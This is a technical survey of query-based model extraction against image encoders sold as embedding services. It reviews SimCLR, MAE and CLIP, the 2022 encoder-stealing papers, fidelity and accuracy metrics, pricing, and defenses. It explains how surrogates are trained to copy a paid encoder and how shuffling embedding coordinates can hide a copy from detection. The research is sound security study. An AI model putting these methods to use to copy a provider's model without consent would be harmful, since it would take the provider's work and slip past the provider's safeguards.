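# Copying Self-Supervised and CLIP-Style Image Encoders by Training on Their Embeddings

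## Image encoders, embedding services and the attacker's position

An image encoder is a neural network that maps a picture to a fixed-length list of numbers, called the picture's embedding. Other programs use embeddings to classify pictures or search large collections. Some companies sell embeddings over the internet and keep the encoder private. A customer who collects enough embeddings can train a second network to produce the same ones, and then no longer needs the seller. The private network is the target encoder (some papers call it the victim), and the customer's imitation is the surrogate encoder.

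Research on copying these encoders began in 2022 with papers from three groups. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) at Duke University trained surrogates to bring their embeddings closer to the target encoder's, and reused each purchased embedding for altered versions of the same image. In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) proposed a contrastive loss, which also pushes the embeddings of different images apart. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) in Toronto compared a range of losses and argued that existing defenses are poorly suited to encoders.

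### Embeddings and the classifiers built on them

An encoder $f$ maps an image $x$ to an embedding $f(x)$, a point in $d$-dimensional space, where $d$ depends on the network. In the experiments of Dziedzic and colleagues, encoders trained on small images return 512 numbers and a larger encoder returns 2,048. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, and the useful information is in the positions of the embeddings relative to each other. A good encoder places images of similar things close together, so a simple rule can separate trucks from frogs.

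The usual simple classifier built on embeddings is a linear probe. An engineer runs every labeled training picture through the encoder, keeps the embeddings, and fits a single linear layer that turns an embedding into one score per class, $s = Wf(x) + b$. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training changes only $W$ and $b$, not the encoder's weights. With ten classes and embeddings of 2,048 numbers, there are 20,490 values to fit, compared with about 11 million in ResNet18, one of the smaller convolutional networks in this literature. Someone with a modest set of labeled pictures and no computing cluster can therefore build a decent classifier, which is a good reason to pay for embeddings.

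The test accuracy of such a probe is also a measure of the encoder's quality, and the attack papers evaluate their copies in much the same way. Liu and colleagues train a somewhat larger classifier, with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with linear-probe results from other work.

### Pre-training without labels

The encoders in this report are trained without labels, which cost money to produce. Self-supervised pre-training gives the network a task whose answers are already in the data.

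In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced at Google, the puzzle is to pick out two altered versions of one picture from a crowd of others. Take a batch of $N$ images. Crop, flip, recolor and blur each one at random, twice over, to get $2N$ augmented views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. A view and any of the $2(N-1)$ views of other images form a negative pair. Each view goes through the encoder, which gives a vector $h$, and then through a small extra network called the projection head, which gives a vector $z$. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

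$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1,\,k\neq i}^{2N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all positive pairs, taking each pair in both orders.

The loss is low only when a view is clearly more similar to its true partner than to the other views, its rivals. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have a loss of $\log(2N-1)$, about 9 for the default batch of 4,096 images, which is no better than guessing. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If the partner has similarity 0.9 and a rival has 0.5, the partner's term is 1.5 times the rival's at $\tau = 1$ and 55 times at $\tau = 0.1$. A low temperature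 thus concentrates training on the rivals hardest to tell from the partner. But accuracy falls if the temperature is too low. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Chen and colleagues measured a linear-probe accuracy of 64.4% at $\tau = 0.1$, 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

After training, they discard the projection head because $h$ works better than $z$ as an embedding, by more than 10 percentage points. They attribute this to the loss, which makes $z$ insensitive to the alterations, so the head can drop information that $h$ still holds. To check this, they trained small networks to predict how far an image had been rotated. The networks were right 67.6% of the time using $h$ and 25.6% using the head's output, where chance is 25%. A buyer of embeddings would normally receive $h$, so two views of one picture have similar but not identical embeddings.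 Several copying methods rely on that similarity.

Attacks have also targeted MoCo and SimSiam, which are closely related to SimCLR. MoCo takes its negatives from a queue of embeddings from earlier batches. SimSiam uses no negatives, and avoids collapsing to a single embedding by putting a prediction head on only one of its two branches and blocking the training signal through the other.

Masked-image reconstruction trains an encoder on a different task, filling in the hidden parts of a picture. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each picture into square patches and hide a random 75% of them. The encoder receives only the remaining patches, which number 49 out of 196 for a standard picture. A much lighter network, the decoder, takes the encoder's output together with placeholders for the missing patches and fills in the pixels. The loss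 is the mean squared difference between the true and reconstructed pixels, over the hidden patches only. After training, they discard the decoder and give the encoder whole pictures. The method and the resulting encoder are both called MAE.

No term in that loss rewards the encoder for giving two views of a picture the same embedding. Augmentation also matters less to MAE than to SimCLR. Recoloring is crucial to SimCLR, but adding it to random cropping lowered MAE's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 73.5% to 71.9%. A linear probe on the embeddings also understates the encoder's overall quality. The same network reached 84.9% when He and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights, which a customer who receives only embeddings cannot do.

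CLIP, from OpenAI, learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder side by side. In a batch of $N$ pairs there are $N \times N$ ways to match a picture with a text, and $N$ of them are right. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of picture $i$ and $v_j$ that of text $j$, both scaled to length 1, and let $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$. The loss is

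$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand term trains the model to match picture $i$ to its text, and the right-hand term trains it to match text $i$ to its picture. The form is close to SimCLR's, with a caption in place of the second view. The temperature is learned, starting at 0.07. With batches of 32,768, each picture is compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones. A random crop is the only augmentation.

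CLIP embeds images and text in one shared space, so it can classify an image without any labeled images by embedding the class names as text and picking the one nearest to the image. It matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labeled examples. The shared space also makes CLIP harder to copy accurately. If a surrogate's embeddings were all rotated in the same way, a linear probe would work just as well because it can learn the rotation, but matching the embeddings against CLIP's text embeddings would fail because those would not be rotated.

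### Embedding services and their prices

Liu and colleagues call the sale of embeddings "encoder as a service". The customer sends an image, gets its embedding back, and trains whatever classifier they like on it. In the older kind of service, the provider runs a finished classifier and returns a label or class probabilities. Sha and colleagues named Cohere, OpenAI and Clarifai as sellers of embeddings when they wrote. Liu and colleagues attacked one paid service, Clarifai's General Embedding model, which cost $3.20 per 1,000 queries.

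In 2026, at least two large cloud companies offer services that return embeddings for images. In its AWS documentation, Amazon describes Nova Multimodal Embeddings as a model that turns text, images and video into vectors for search and retrieval. Customers can choose among several embedding lengths and send large jobs for delayed processing (AWS, *Announcing Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings*, 2025). Google's Gemini Embedding 2 has been generally available since April 22, 2026. It takes text, images, documents, audio and video, accepts up to six images per request, and returns 3,072 numbers unless the customer asks for fewer (Google, *Gemini Embedding 2* documentation page). Customers can also shorten the vectors to save storage, and Google recommends 1,536 or 768 numbers for efficiency (*Building with Gemini Embedding 2*).

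In its late-2026 price list, Google charges $0.00012 per image ($0.12 per 1,000), with a free tier and half price for batch jobs. The standard price is about one twenty-seventh of what Clarifai charged in 2022, which changes the financial case for copying an encoder. The table applies both companies' prices to three jobs: making the 5,000 queries that Liu and colleagues used to copy Clarifai's encoder, embedding every training and test picture in their four classification tasks, and embedding ImageNet once.

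| Job | Images | Clarifai, 2022 | Google, 2026 | Google, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for copying Clarifai's encoder | 5,000 | $16 | $0.60 | $0.30 |
| Embedding four classification datasets | 291,128 | $932 | $35 | $17 |
| One pass over ImageNet | 1,300,000 | $4,160 | $156 | $78 |

Liu and colleagues presented the gap between $16 and $932 as the attacker's gain. At Google's price, the same gap is about $34, which is hardly worth the effort for a customer with one small project. It would still matter to someone who embeds hundreds of millions of images or wants to sell the copy. Cheap queries also weaken the case for attacks designed to use few of them, but providers can still monitor queries for suspicious patterns and restrict access, as Zhao, Li and colleagues point out in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025). The low price does not make Google's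 encoder easy to copy. It handles five kinds of input, while most of the targets in the 2022 experiments were small networks trained on small images.

### What the attacker can see

The attacker in these papers is an ordinary customer with a paid account and a collection of unlabeled pictures, called the surrogate dataset. They may send any image, including altered versions of one they have already sent, and each one counts against the query budget. The service returns only the embedding, so the attacker never sees the network's internal layers or the gradients that would show how the output changes with the weights.

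An attacker may therefore have to work without the target's weights, architecture, training images, training loss and augmentations. For example, Liu and colleagues did not know how Clarifai had trained its encoder or what data, architecture and image size it had used. They did know the embedding's length, since anyone can count the numbers the service returns.

The experiments differ in how much they assume the attacker knows, which matters when comparing their results. By default, Liu and colleagues assume very little knowledge. Their attacker uses ImageNet images to train a ResNet34 surrogate, while the target is a ResNet18 trained on a different dataset. They also test attackers who have part of the target's training data, or different images from the same source. Sha and colleagues consider an attacker with the target's whole training set and one with no information about it, and they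 test both matching and different architectures. Dziedzic and colleagues give the attacker more in some respects. Their algorithm starts from an architecture similar to the target's, and one variant gives the attacker access to the target's projection head, which a provider would normally have discarded.

The aims also differ slightly. Liu and colleagues want a copy that takes few queries to make and supports classifiers as accurate as those built on the original. Sha and colleagues also measure how often classifiers built on the two encoders agree, because a copy that behaves like the original can help an attacker prepare further attacks on the original.

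All of these attacks copy an encoder through queries, which differs from stealing the weight file. A thief who breaks into the provider's storage, or bribes someone with access, gets an exact copy of the encoder and needs no surrogate dataset or training. Ordinary computer security defends against this kind of theft. A customer who copies the encoder through queries doesn't break into anything, and ends up with different weights, perhaps in a different architecture, that give roughly the same outputs on the pictures they tried and may or may not do so on others. Side-channel attacks fall between the two. In these, a program on the same machine as the model monitors the hardware while the model runs. Liu and colleagues cite one that targeted classifiers by monitoring traffic on the PCI bus, which connects a computer's components.

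Much of the evidence on large encoders comes from attacks on models that are already public. OpenAI published CLIP's weights along with the paper, and the SimCLR encoder that Google trained on ImageNet is public too. Liu and colleagues attacked both, and concede that doing so is "not practically relevant". They present the experiments as preparation for a time when companies keep their best image encoders private, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 after releasing its earlier language models. Public models are reasonable stand-ins for this purpose, but a real attacker could also download CLIP and use it as it is, so copying a private encoder is worthwhile only if the copy is better than the free ones.

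### The recurring datasets

A few small image collections appear throughout the experiments as training data for targets, as surrogate data or as classification tasks. CIFAR10 has 60,000 tiny color pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and CIFAR100 is the same size but has 100 classes. STL10 resembles CIFAR10 but has larger pictures, and its 100,000 unlabeled images make it a convenient surrogate dataset. SVHN contains house-number digits from Google Street View, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes. MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) each contain 70,000 grayscale pictures. MNIST is nearly useless for telling a good encoder from a mediocre one, because the three targets that Liu and colleagues trained on different collections all scored between 97.6% and 97.9% on it. The same targets scored between 75.0% and 80.7% on GTSRB, which Liu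 and colleagues treat as the hardest of their four tasks.

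## What counts as a copy of an encoder

Papers on encoder stealing use the word "copy" for four different results. An attacker may recover the target's weights, reproduce its embeddings, reproduce the predictions of classifiers built on it, or build classifiers that are as accurate as those built on the target. Equal accuracy is the easiest to reach, and all three 2022 attack papers report it. A surrogate can match the target's accuracy without matching its weights, embeddings, or predictions, so the same network can look like a near-perfect copy or a poor one depending on what the experimenter measures.

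### Recovered parameters

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call the recovery of every weight "exact extraction" and rule it out for most ordinary networks. If a neuron passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves them unchanged. Infinitely many weight settings therefore give the same outputs, and a customer who sees only the outputs cannot tell which setting the network uses.

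Queries can achieve at most functional equivalence, meaning that the surrogate $f_s$ matches the target $f_t$ on every possible input $x$, so $f_s(x) = f_t(x)$. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for networks with one hidden layer, given outputs at 64-bit precision. Their attack moves along a line through the input space, finds the points where a single neuron switches on or off, and computes that neuron's weights from the change in slope. They also prove that this kind of copying is impractical in the worst case, because some two-layer networks with $3k$ hidden neurons need on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values each input coordinate can take (256 for a pixel).

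Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, show how to recover the parameters of a single attention head of width $d$ with about $d^2$ queries. They also prove that with several heads in parallel, as in nearly all practical transformers, different parameters can produce the same function, so queries alone cannot determine which parameters the target has. The 2022 attacks on image encoders train a surrogate instead of trying to recover the target's parameters. When the surrogate has a different architecture, as it often does, the two models have no corresponding weights to compare.

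### Matching embeddings

A weaker demand is that the two encoders return nearly the same vector for each image in some test collection. The obvious measure is the average distance,

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f_t(x_i) - f_s(x_i) \rVert_2$$

Comparing embeddings directly needs no labels and no downstream task. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, favor this approach because, they argue, a classifier reduces hundreds of numbers to one label, and its result also depends on which task the experimenter picked and how they trained the classifier. To compare two encoders, they subtract the average embedding, scale each vector to length 1, take the absolute cosine similarity between the two encoders' vectors for the same image, and average over 20,000 images. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity determines distance, since $\lVert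 a-b\rVert = \sqrt{2(1-\cos(a,b))}$, but for vectors of other lengths the two measures can differ a lot.

### Matching predictions and matching accuracy

The other two standards need a downstream task with labeled test images $(x_i, y_i)$. Let $g_t$ be a classifier trained on the target's embeddings and $g_s$ one trained on the surrogate's. Liu and colleagues define target accuracy and stolen accuracy as

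$$\mathrm{TA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g_t(f_t(x_i)) = y_i], \qquad \mathrm{SA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g_s(f_s(x_i)) = y_i]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They summarize an attack by the ratio SA/TA, as a percentage. Agreement, which much of the literature calls fidelity, leaves out the true labels:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g_t(f_t(x_i)) = g_s(f_s(x_i))]$$

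Agreement includes images that both classifiers mislabel in the same way. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) therefore also measures joint accuracy, the share of images that both classifiers label correctly.

Accuracy puts only loose limits on agreement. If exactly one classifier is right about an image, they disagree on it, and if both are right, they agree. It follows that

$$\mathrm{TA} + \mathrm{SA} - 1 \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1 - |\mathrm{TA} - \mathrm{SA}|$$

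Two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images have an accuracy ratio of 100%, but they may agree on every image or on as few as 60% of them.

A copy also can't be expected to agree perfectly with its target. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained Fashion-MNIST classifiers on the same set of labels from a target, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the images. Agreement on test images was 93.4%. When they fixed both, leaving only small irregularities in GPU arithmetic, it rose only to 93.7%. On images of random noise, it was around 60%. So 93% may be close to the maximum on one set of images, and the same pair of models can agree far less on another. An attacker learns more from each image by training on embeddings than on labels, so the maximum may be higher for embeddings.

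Which standard matters depends on what the attacker wants. Accuracy is enough for someone who wants to stop paying for embeddings, but someone preparing an attack on the original needs a copy that agrees with it. The vectors themselves must match for a customer who has already filled a search index with purchased embeddings and wants to add to it for free. Average agreement may not be enough for someone who cares about particular groups of people in the data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the finding that models of similar accuracy can differ in fairness, and examines whether stolen models with high agreement behave like their targets.

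### Rotating every embedding

A thought experiment separates the standards cleanly. Suppose the attacker ends up with a surrogate for which $f_s(x) = Qf_t(x)$, where $Q$ is one fixed orthogonal matrix, meaning $Q^\top Q = I$. Such a matrix rotates or reflects the whole cloud of embeddings and preserves every length and every angle within it. If $Wf_t(x) + b$ is a linear probe on the target, then a probe with weights $WQ^\top$ does the same job on the surrogate:

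$$(WQ^\top)\,Qf_t(x) + b = Wf_t(x) + b$$

With weights $WQ^\top$, the probe gives every image the same scores as before, so agreement and the ratio are both 100%. The usual penalty on large weights makes no difference, because $WQ^\top$ has the same norm as $W$. The customer does have to retrain the probe, since the old $W$ would give meaningless scores on rotated embeddings.

The distance between the two encoders' embeddings, however, is large. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation leaves a vector nearly perpendicular to its original direction and about 1.4 times its length away from where it started, which is about as far apart as two unrelated vectors of that length would be. If the target is CLIP, the rotated image embeddings also no longer match the text encoder's embeddings.

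The attacker can undo the rotation if they notice it. They have the target's embeddings for their own images, and they can determine $Q$ from about as many images as the embedding has dimensions. The standard method is orthogonal Procrustes. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) applies it to pairs of separately trained CLIP-style models to test how far a single rotation can align them.

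A thief could try to hide the theft by shuffling the order of the numbers in each embedding, which amounts to multiplying it by a simple kind of orthogonal matrix. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues did this to a copy of an encoder trained on CIFAR10. Its cosine score fell from 0.504 to 0.002, about what they measured for encoders unrelated to the target. A second score, based on an estimate of the information the two sets of embeddings share, barely changed (0.73 before, 0.74 after).

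The second score withstands the shuffle that defeats the cosine score, but it is poor at telling copies from unrelated encoders, which the cosine score does well. The second score is 0 for a network with random weights and 1 for the target itself. An unrelated encoder trained on CIFAR100 scored 0.63, not far below the copy. With an SVHN target, unrelated encoders scored 0.90 and copies scored between 0.93 and 0.96. The authors suspect that their approximation of shared information causes this.

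Providers can also use rotations to defend against copying. The defense in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) transforms embeddings differently for each account while keeping them useful for classification. An attacker who spreads queries over several accounts then cannot simply pool the results, because the embeddings do not share a coordinate system.

### Measured distances

The standards can also give different results in ordinary attacks, which involve no rotation. Dziedzic and colleagues measured how far copies of a CIFAR10 encoder lay from the target after 9,000 queries. For comparison, they trained another encoder with the same data and architecture but a different random seed. The table also includes the linear-probe accuracies they report for what appears to be the same setup. MSE is mean squared error, a regression loss. InfoNCE (the kind of loss SimCLR uses) and SoftNN (soft nearest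 neighbor) are contrastive losses.

| Encoder | Distance from target | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Independent, new seed | 34.1 | – | – | – |
| Copy, MSE | 26.6 | 75.5% | 64.8% | 58.8% |
| Copy, InfoNCE | 44 | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Copy, SoftNN | 14.4 | 76.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% |

The InfoNCE copy is farther from the target than an encoder that never saw the target's outputs, but it ties on CIFAR10 accuracy with the MSE copy, which is much closer to the target. That independent encoder differs from the target only in its seed, so its accuracy should be about the same as the target's, and it would pass the accuracy test without any copying.

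The InfoNCE copy's large distance from the target probably comes from the lengths of its vectors. The loss compares vectors by their direction, so training does little to make the surrogate match the target's lengths, and the distance can stay large even when the directions are close. The cosine scores support this. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues also trained their copies with InfoNCE, and the copy they made by querying a CIFAR10 target with CIFAR10 images scored 0.95, compared with almost exactly 0 for independent encoders.

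More queries do not remove the mismatch. With 50,000 queries, the MSE copy's distance fell to 14.6, while the InfoNCE copy's fell only to 40. With an ImageNet target and again 50,000 CIFAR10 queries, the MSE copy was closer (25.2 against 36.2), but the InfoNCE copy was more accurate on three of five tasks, including STL10 (56.8% against 27.3%).

Agreement and accuracy are much more closely related. Sha and colleagues plotted one against the other for their attacks and fitted a line on which accuracy is 0.940 times agreement. They conclude that agreement can be used alongside accuracy to measure an attack's success. Their attacks range from near failures to good copies, and over such a range the two measures would almost inevitably rise together, because a surrogate with useless embeddings scores poorly on both. The line also cannot hold up to an agreement of 1, where the copy's accuracy must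 equal the target's, whatever that is.

Accuracy and agreement are less closely linked among good copies. When Sha and colleagues copied a SimSiam encoder into different architectures, a ResNet18 surrogate had 85.6% agreement and a MobileNetV2 surrogate 81.2%, yet their accuracies were almost equal, at 83.5% and 83.2%. When the target was trained with BYOL, a method related to SimSiam, the MobileNetV2 surrogate agreed with it slightly less often than a DenseNet161 surrogate did but was 2.6 points more accurate. Accuracy is a decent stand-in for agreement for judging whether an attack worked at all, but not for ranking two attacks that both worked.

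### Why a ratio needs a no-query baseline

An attacker with a few thousand images could train an encoder on them without contacting the target. Liu and colleagues compared this with copying in one setting, with a CIFAR10 target encoder and GTSRB traffic sign classification as the downstream task. An encoder pre-trained with SimCLR on the attacker's 2,500 images reached 71.40% accuracy. A copy made by sending the same images to the target reached 79.17%, and the target itself reached 80.67%.

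The copy's ratio is $79.17/80.67$, or 98%. That sounds like near-perfect theft, but the encoder made without a single query already has a ratio of 88.5%. Only the part above the baseline is due to copying. If BA is the accuracy of the no-query encoder, the share of the gap that the attack closes is

$$\frac{\mathrm{SA} - \mathrm{BA}}{\mathrm{TA} - \mathrm{BA}} = \frac{79.17 - 71.40}{80.67 - 71.40} = \frac{7.77}{9.27} \approx 84\%$$

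(Their main results give 79.43% for the same attack, which would make it 87%.) This is still a strong result. The baseline matters more for weak attacks. A variant that used no augmented images reached 51.50%, a ratio of 64%, which is much worse than not querying at all.

The share of the gap becomes unstable when the target is barely better than the baseline, as it would be on MNIST. It also depends on how strong a baseline the experimenter chose. A free public encoder would be a stronger baseline than SimCLR trained on 2,500 images.

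Agreement also needs a baseline, since two good classifiers agree largely because both are right. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images and measured a looser kind of agreement, based on the five most likely classes. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's public labels, without querying the target, reached 93.9% agreement. Using the target's outputs for all 1.3 million training images raised that to 94.6%.

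Sha and colleagues used a copy to design images that fool the target, and compared them with images made on a baseline model that had no connection to the target. The strongest attack images made on the baseline cut the target's accuracy to 19.4%, and those made on the copy cut it to 13.1%.

Few papers report such baselines, so their main results are hard to compare. Common standards came late even for attacks on image classifiers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) describes itself as the first systematic attempt at a shared method for evaluating them.

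### Ratios above 100%

On SVHN, the house-number task, all three copies that Liu and colleagues made of their own encoders were much more accurate than their targets. The copy of the CIFAR10 encoder scored 77.04% and its target 59.63%, a ratio of 129%. A perfect copy would have a ratio of exactly 100%, so the higher ratio does not mean better copying. By the inequality above, the two classifiers must disagree on at least 17% of the test images.

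Liu and colleagues suspect that SVHN resembles the attacker's ImageNet pictures more than the targets' training images, so the surrogate learned features better suited to SVHN. The surrogate's architecture may also contribute. In another of their tests, the target, an older design called VGG19, reached only 26.88% accuracy on GTSRB, while the ResNet34 surrogate reached 41.69%, or 155% of the target's accuracy.

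Dziedzic and colleagues showed the effect of the attacker's images more directly. They copied a CIFAR10 encoder with InfoNCE, using SVHN images as queries, and tested the copy as the number of queries grew.

| Queries | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50.5% | 72.7% |
| 10,000 | 59.3% | 73.1% |
| 20,000 | 69.3% | 72.8% |
| 50,000 | 71.8% | 67.1% |
| Target | 79.0% | 65.1% |

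At 10,000 queries, the ratio was 112% on SVHN and 75% on CIFAR10. The surrogate had become good at house numbers, which it had seen, but was still poor at animals and vehicles. With more queries, its performance moved closer to the target's on both datasets, improving on CIFAR10 and getting worse on SVHN. For someone who only wants to read house numbers, the less faithful copy made with 10,000 queries was more useful.

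### Extraction and distillation

Training one network on another's outputs is also a routine engineering technique, called knowledge distillation. A developer trains a student network to imitate a teacher, often because the student is smaller and needs less compute. In the classic version for classifiers, the developer raises each of the teacher's class probabilities to the power $1/T$, rescales them to sum to 1, and uses the result as the student's training target. A temperature $T$ above 1 evens out the probabilities, so the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher rates as more likely. Jagielski and colleagues used this procedure, with $T = 1.5$, as an attack.

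Theft and distillation can therefore use the same loss function. They differ in whether the owner consents, and so in how much access the copier has. An owner who distills their own encoder can use its weights, internal layers and training data, and can query it without limit.

Some distillation losses work poorly on embeddings. Liu and colleagues tried treating the numbers in each embedding as class scores, converting them to probabilities with a softmax and distilling those. The surrogate reached 9.54% accuracy on GTSRB, compared with 79.43% for their own method. Sha and colleagues had a similar result with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common distillation loss that compares probability distributions. It gave 21.3% agreement on CIFAR10, compared with 78.5% for squared error. The method probably fails because a softmax makes the numbers sum to 1, so that raising one lowers the others,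 which suits mutually exclusive classes but not the numbers in an embedding.

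## Whether embeddings are easier to copy from than labels

Before 2022, research on model theft concentrated on classifiers. Dziedzic et al. and Sha et al. both argued that a service returning embeddings is easier to copy than one returning labels, because each reply reveals more information.

The argument that embeddings are easier to copy from than labels starts with their size. For each image, an encoder trained on CIFAR10 returns 512 numbers, while a CIFAR10 classifier returns one of ten labels. A label carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, a maximum it reaches only if the attacker's images fall evenly across the ten classes. At the usual 32 bits per number, an embedding takes up 16,384 bits, about 4,900 times as many.

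According to this argument, encoders are easier to copy than classifiers because their longer replies contain more information about the network, so an attacker needs fewer queries to make a good copy. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) makes the same point about queries within classifiers, stating that copying takes fewer queries with probabilities or raw scores than with labels. It adds that labels alone can still be enough if the attacker makes more queries.

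If a classifier is a linear layer on top of an encoder, anyone with the embedding and the layer's weights can compute the label, so the label reveals nothing about the encoder that the embedding doesn't. Zhao and colleagues note that current theory cannot quantify the limits of copying under different constraints, so experiments are needed to measure how much more the embedding reveals.

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) showed that richer outputs contain information that labels lack. They trained a small network to memorize points whose labels were drawn at random from three classes, then trained a second network, the student, on 60% of the points and tested it on the rest. Because the labels were random, the labels of the training points couldn't help predict the others. A student trained on labels got about 30% of the remaining points right, roughly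 what guessing would give. A student trained on the first network's class probabilities got about 50%, so the probabilities must have contained information about points the student had never seen.

### The 2022 comparisons

Sha and colleagues took encoders trained on CIFAR10, added a linear layer for CIFAR10's ten classes, and attacked the result through labels, class probabilities and embeddings. The embedding attack used squared error. They tried four encoders and four sets of query images, and embeddings gave the best copy in every case. For the SimCLR encoder, they report these figures:

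| Query images | Measure | Labels | Probabilities | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Agreement | 71.2% | – | 78.5% |
| STL10 | Accuracy | – | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| SVHN | Agreement | 19.2% | – | 50.7% |

The advantage of embeddings over labels is 7.3 points when the attacker has the target's own training images and 31.5 points when the attacker has only images of house numbers. This is probably because the classifier has to assign every house number to a CIFAR10 class, such as frog or truck. If it puts most of them in two or three classes, each label carries far less than the maximum of 3.3 bits for ten classes, while the embeddings still differ from image to image.

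In a similar test, Dziedzic and colleagues fitted a CIFAR10 final layer to a SimCLR encoder and trained a copy of the resulting classifier on its labels. They compared this copy with a copy of the encoder alone, trained on its embeddings.

| Model | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoder | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Copy from embeddings | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Copy from labels, new final layer | 66.9% | 56.0% | 38.1% |
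| Copy from labels, as stolen | 65.6% | 52.4% | 32.1% |

Training on embeddings again works better than training on labels, by 8.6 points or more. But the improvement on CIFAR10 was fairly modest in both papers, even though a reply containing an embedding is thousands of times longer than one containing a label, and there are reasons to doubt that the extra length explains all of the improvement.

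### The embedding attacker's extra labels

Experimenters measure a stolen encoder's accuracy by fitting a linear probe to the task's labeled training images, 50,000 of them for CIFAR10. An attacker who copies a classifier from its labels needs no probe, because the copy is already a classifier. Comparing the two attacks can therefore favor embeddings simply because the attacker who copies from embeddings has more labeled data.

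This matters most for the house-number result. Sha and colleagues trained both attackers on house numbers and tested them on animals and vehicles, but only the embedding attacker also fitted a linear layer to labeled animals and vehicles. Another experiment by Dziedzic and colleagues suggests how much accuracy such a layer can produce by itself. Copies made with only 500 SVHN queries reached between 35.7% and 39.3% on CIFAR10, depending on the loss. These copies can't have learned much about the target, so most of that accuracy probably came from the linear layer. If the layer helped as much in Sha and colleagues' setup, it would account for more than half of the 31.5 points.

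The row "new final layer" in the second table shows a test of this objection. Dziedzic and colleagues removed the last layer of the classifier they had copied from labels and trained a new one on the same labeled data that the embedding attacker gets. This closed only 1.3 points of a 9.9-point gap on CIFAR10 and 3.6 points of a 12.2-point gap on STL10. So the probe explains a small part of the embedding copy's advantage in that experiment, and the rest is real. The embedding copy appears to be the one made with 9,000 CIFAR10 test images, which resemble the target's training data. If the queries were images of house numbers, the probe would probably matter more.

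### How much of an embedding is useful

The figure of 16,384 bits measures storage, and much of that storage is of no use to an attacker because the fine digits of each number evidently contribute very little. When Sha and colleagues rounded the numbers in each embedding as a defense, the attack worked nearly as well as before. When Dziedzic and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 4 to every number, the copy's CIFAR10 accuracy fell only from 66.3% to 63.4%.

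Mathematically, too, more outputs need not mean fewer queries. Suppose the target is linear, $f(x) = Wx$, where $x$ has $p$ numbers and $f(x)$ has $m$. Each query gives the attacker $m$ equations, one for each row of $W$. But each row has $p$ unknown weights, so the attacker needs $p$ independent queries whether $m$ is 1 or 512. Behrens and Zdeborová confirmed this for linear classifiers. With $p = 1{,}600$ and a single output, the student recovered the teacher's weights after about 1,600 examples, and the number needed did not fall as they added classes.

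A deep encoder is a better case for the attacker, because its outputs share nearly all their layers and every extra output helps determine the shared weights. The gain should still be far smaller than the ratio of the reply lengths.

The best-controlled comparison comes from outside computer vision. In *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Shen, He and colleagues (2021) copied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. For each node, the target returned either an embedding of 64 to 256 numbers, the probabilities of three to eight classes, or coordinates for plotting the node on a two-dimensional map. The attacker trained a surrogate to reproduce this output by regression, then trained the same small classifier on the same labeled nodes. Because all three attacks used these extra labels, the objection about the probe does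 not apply.

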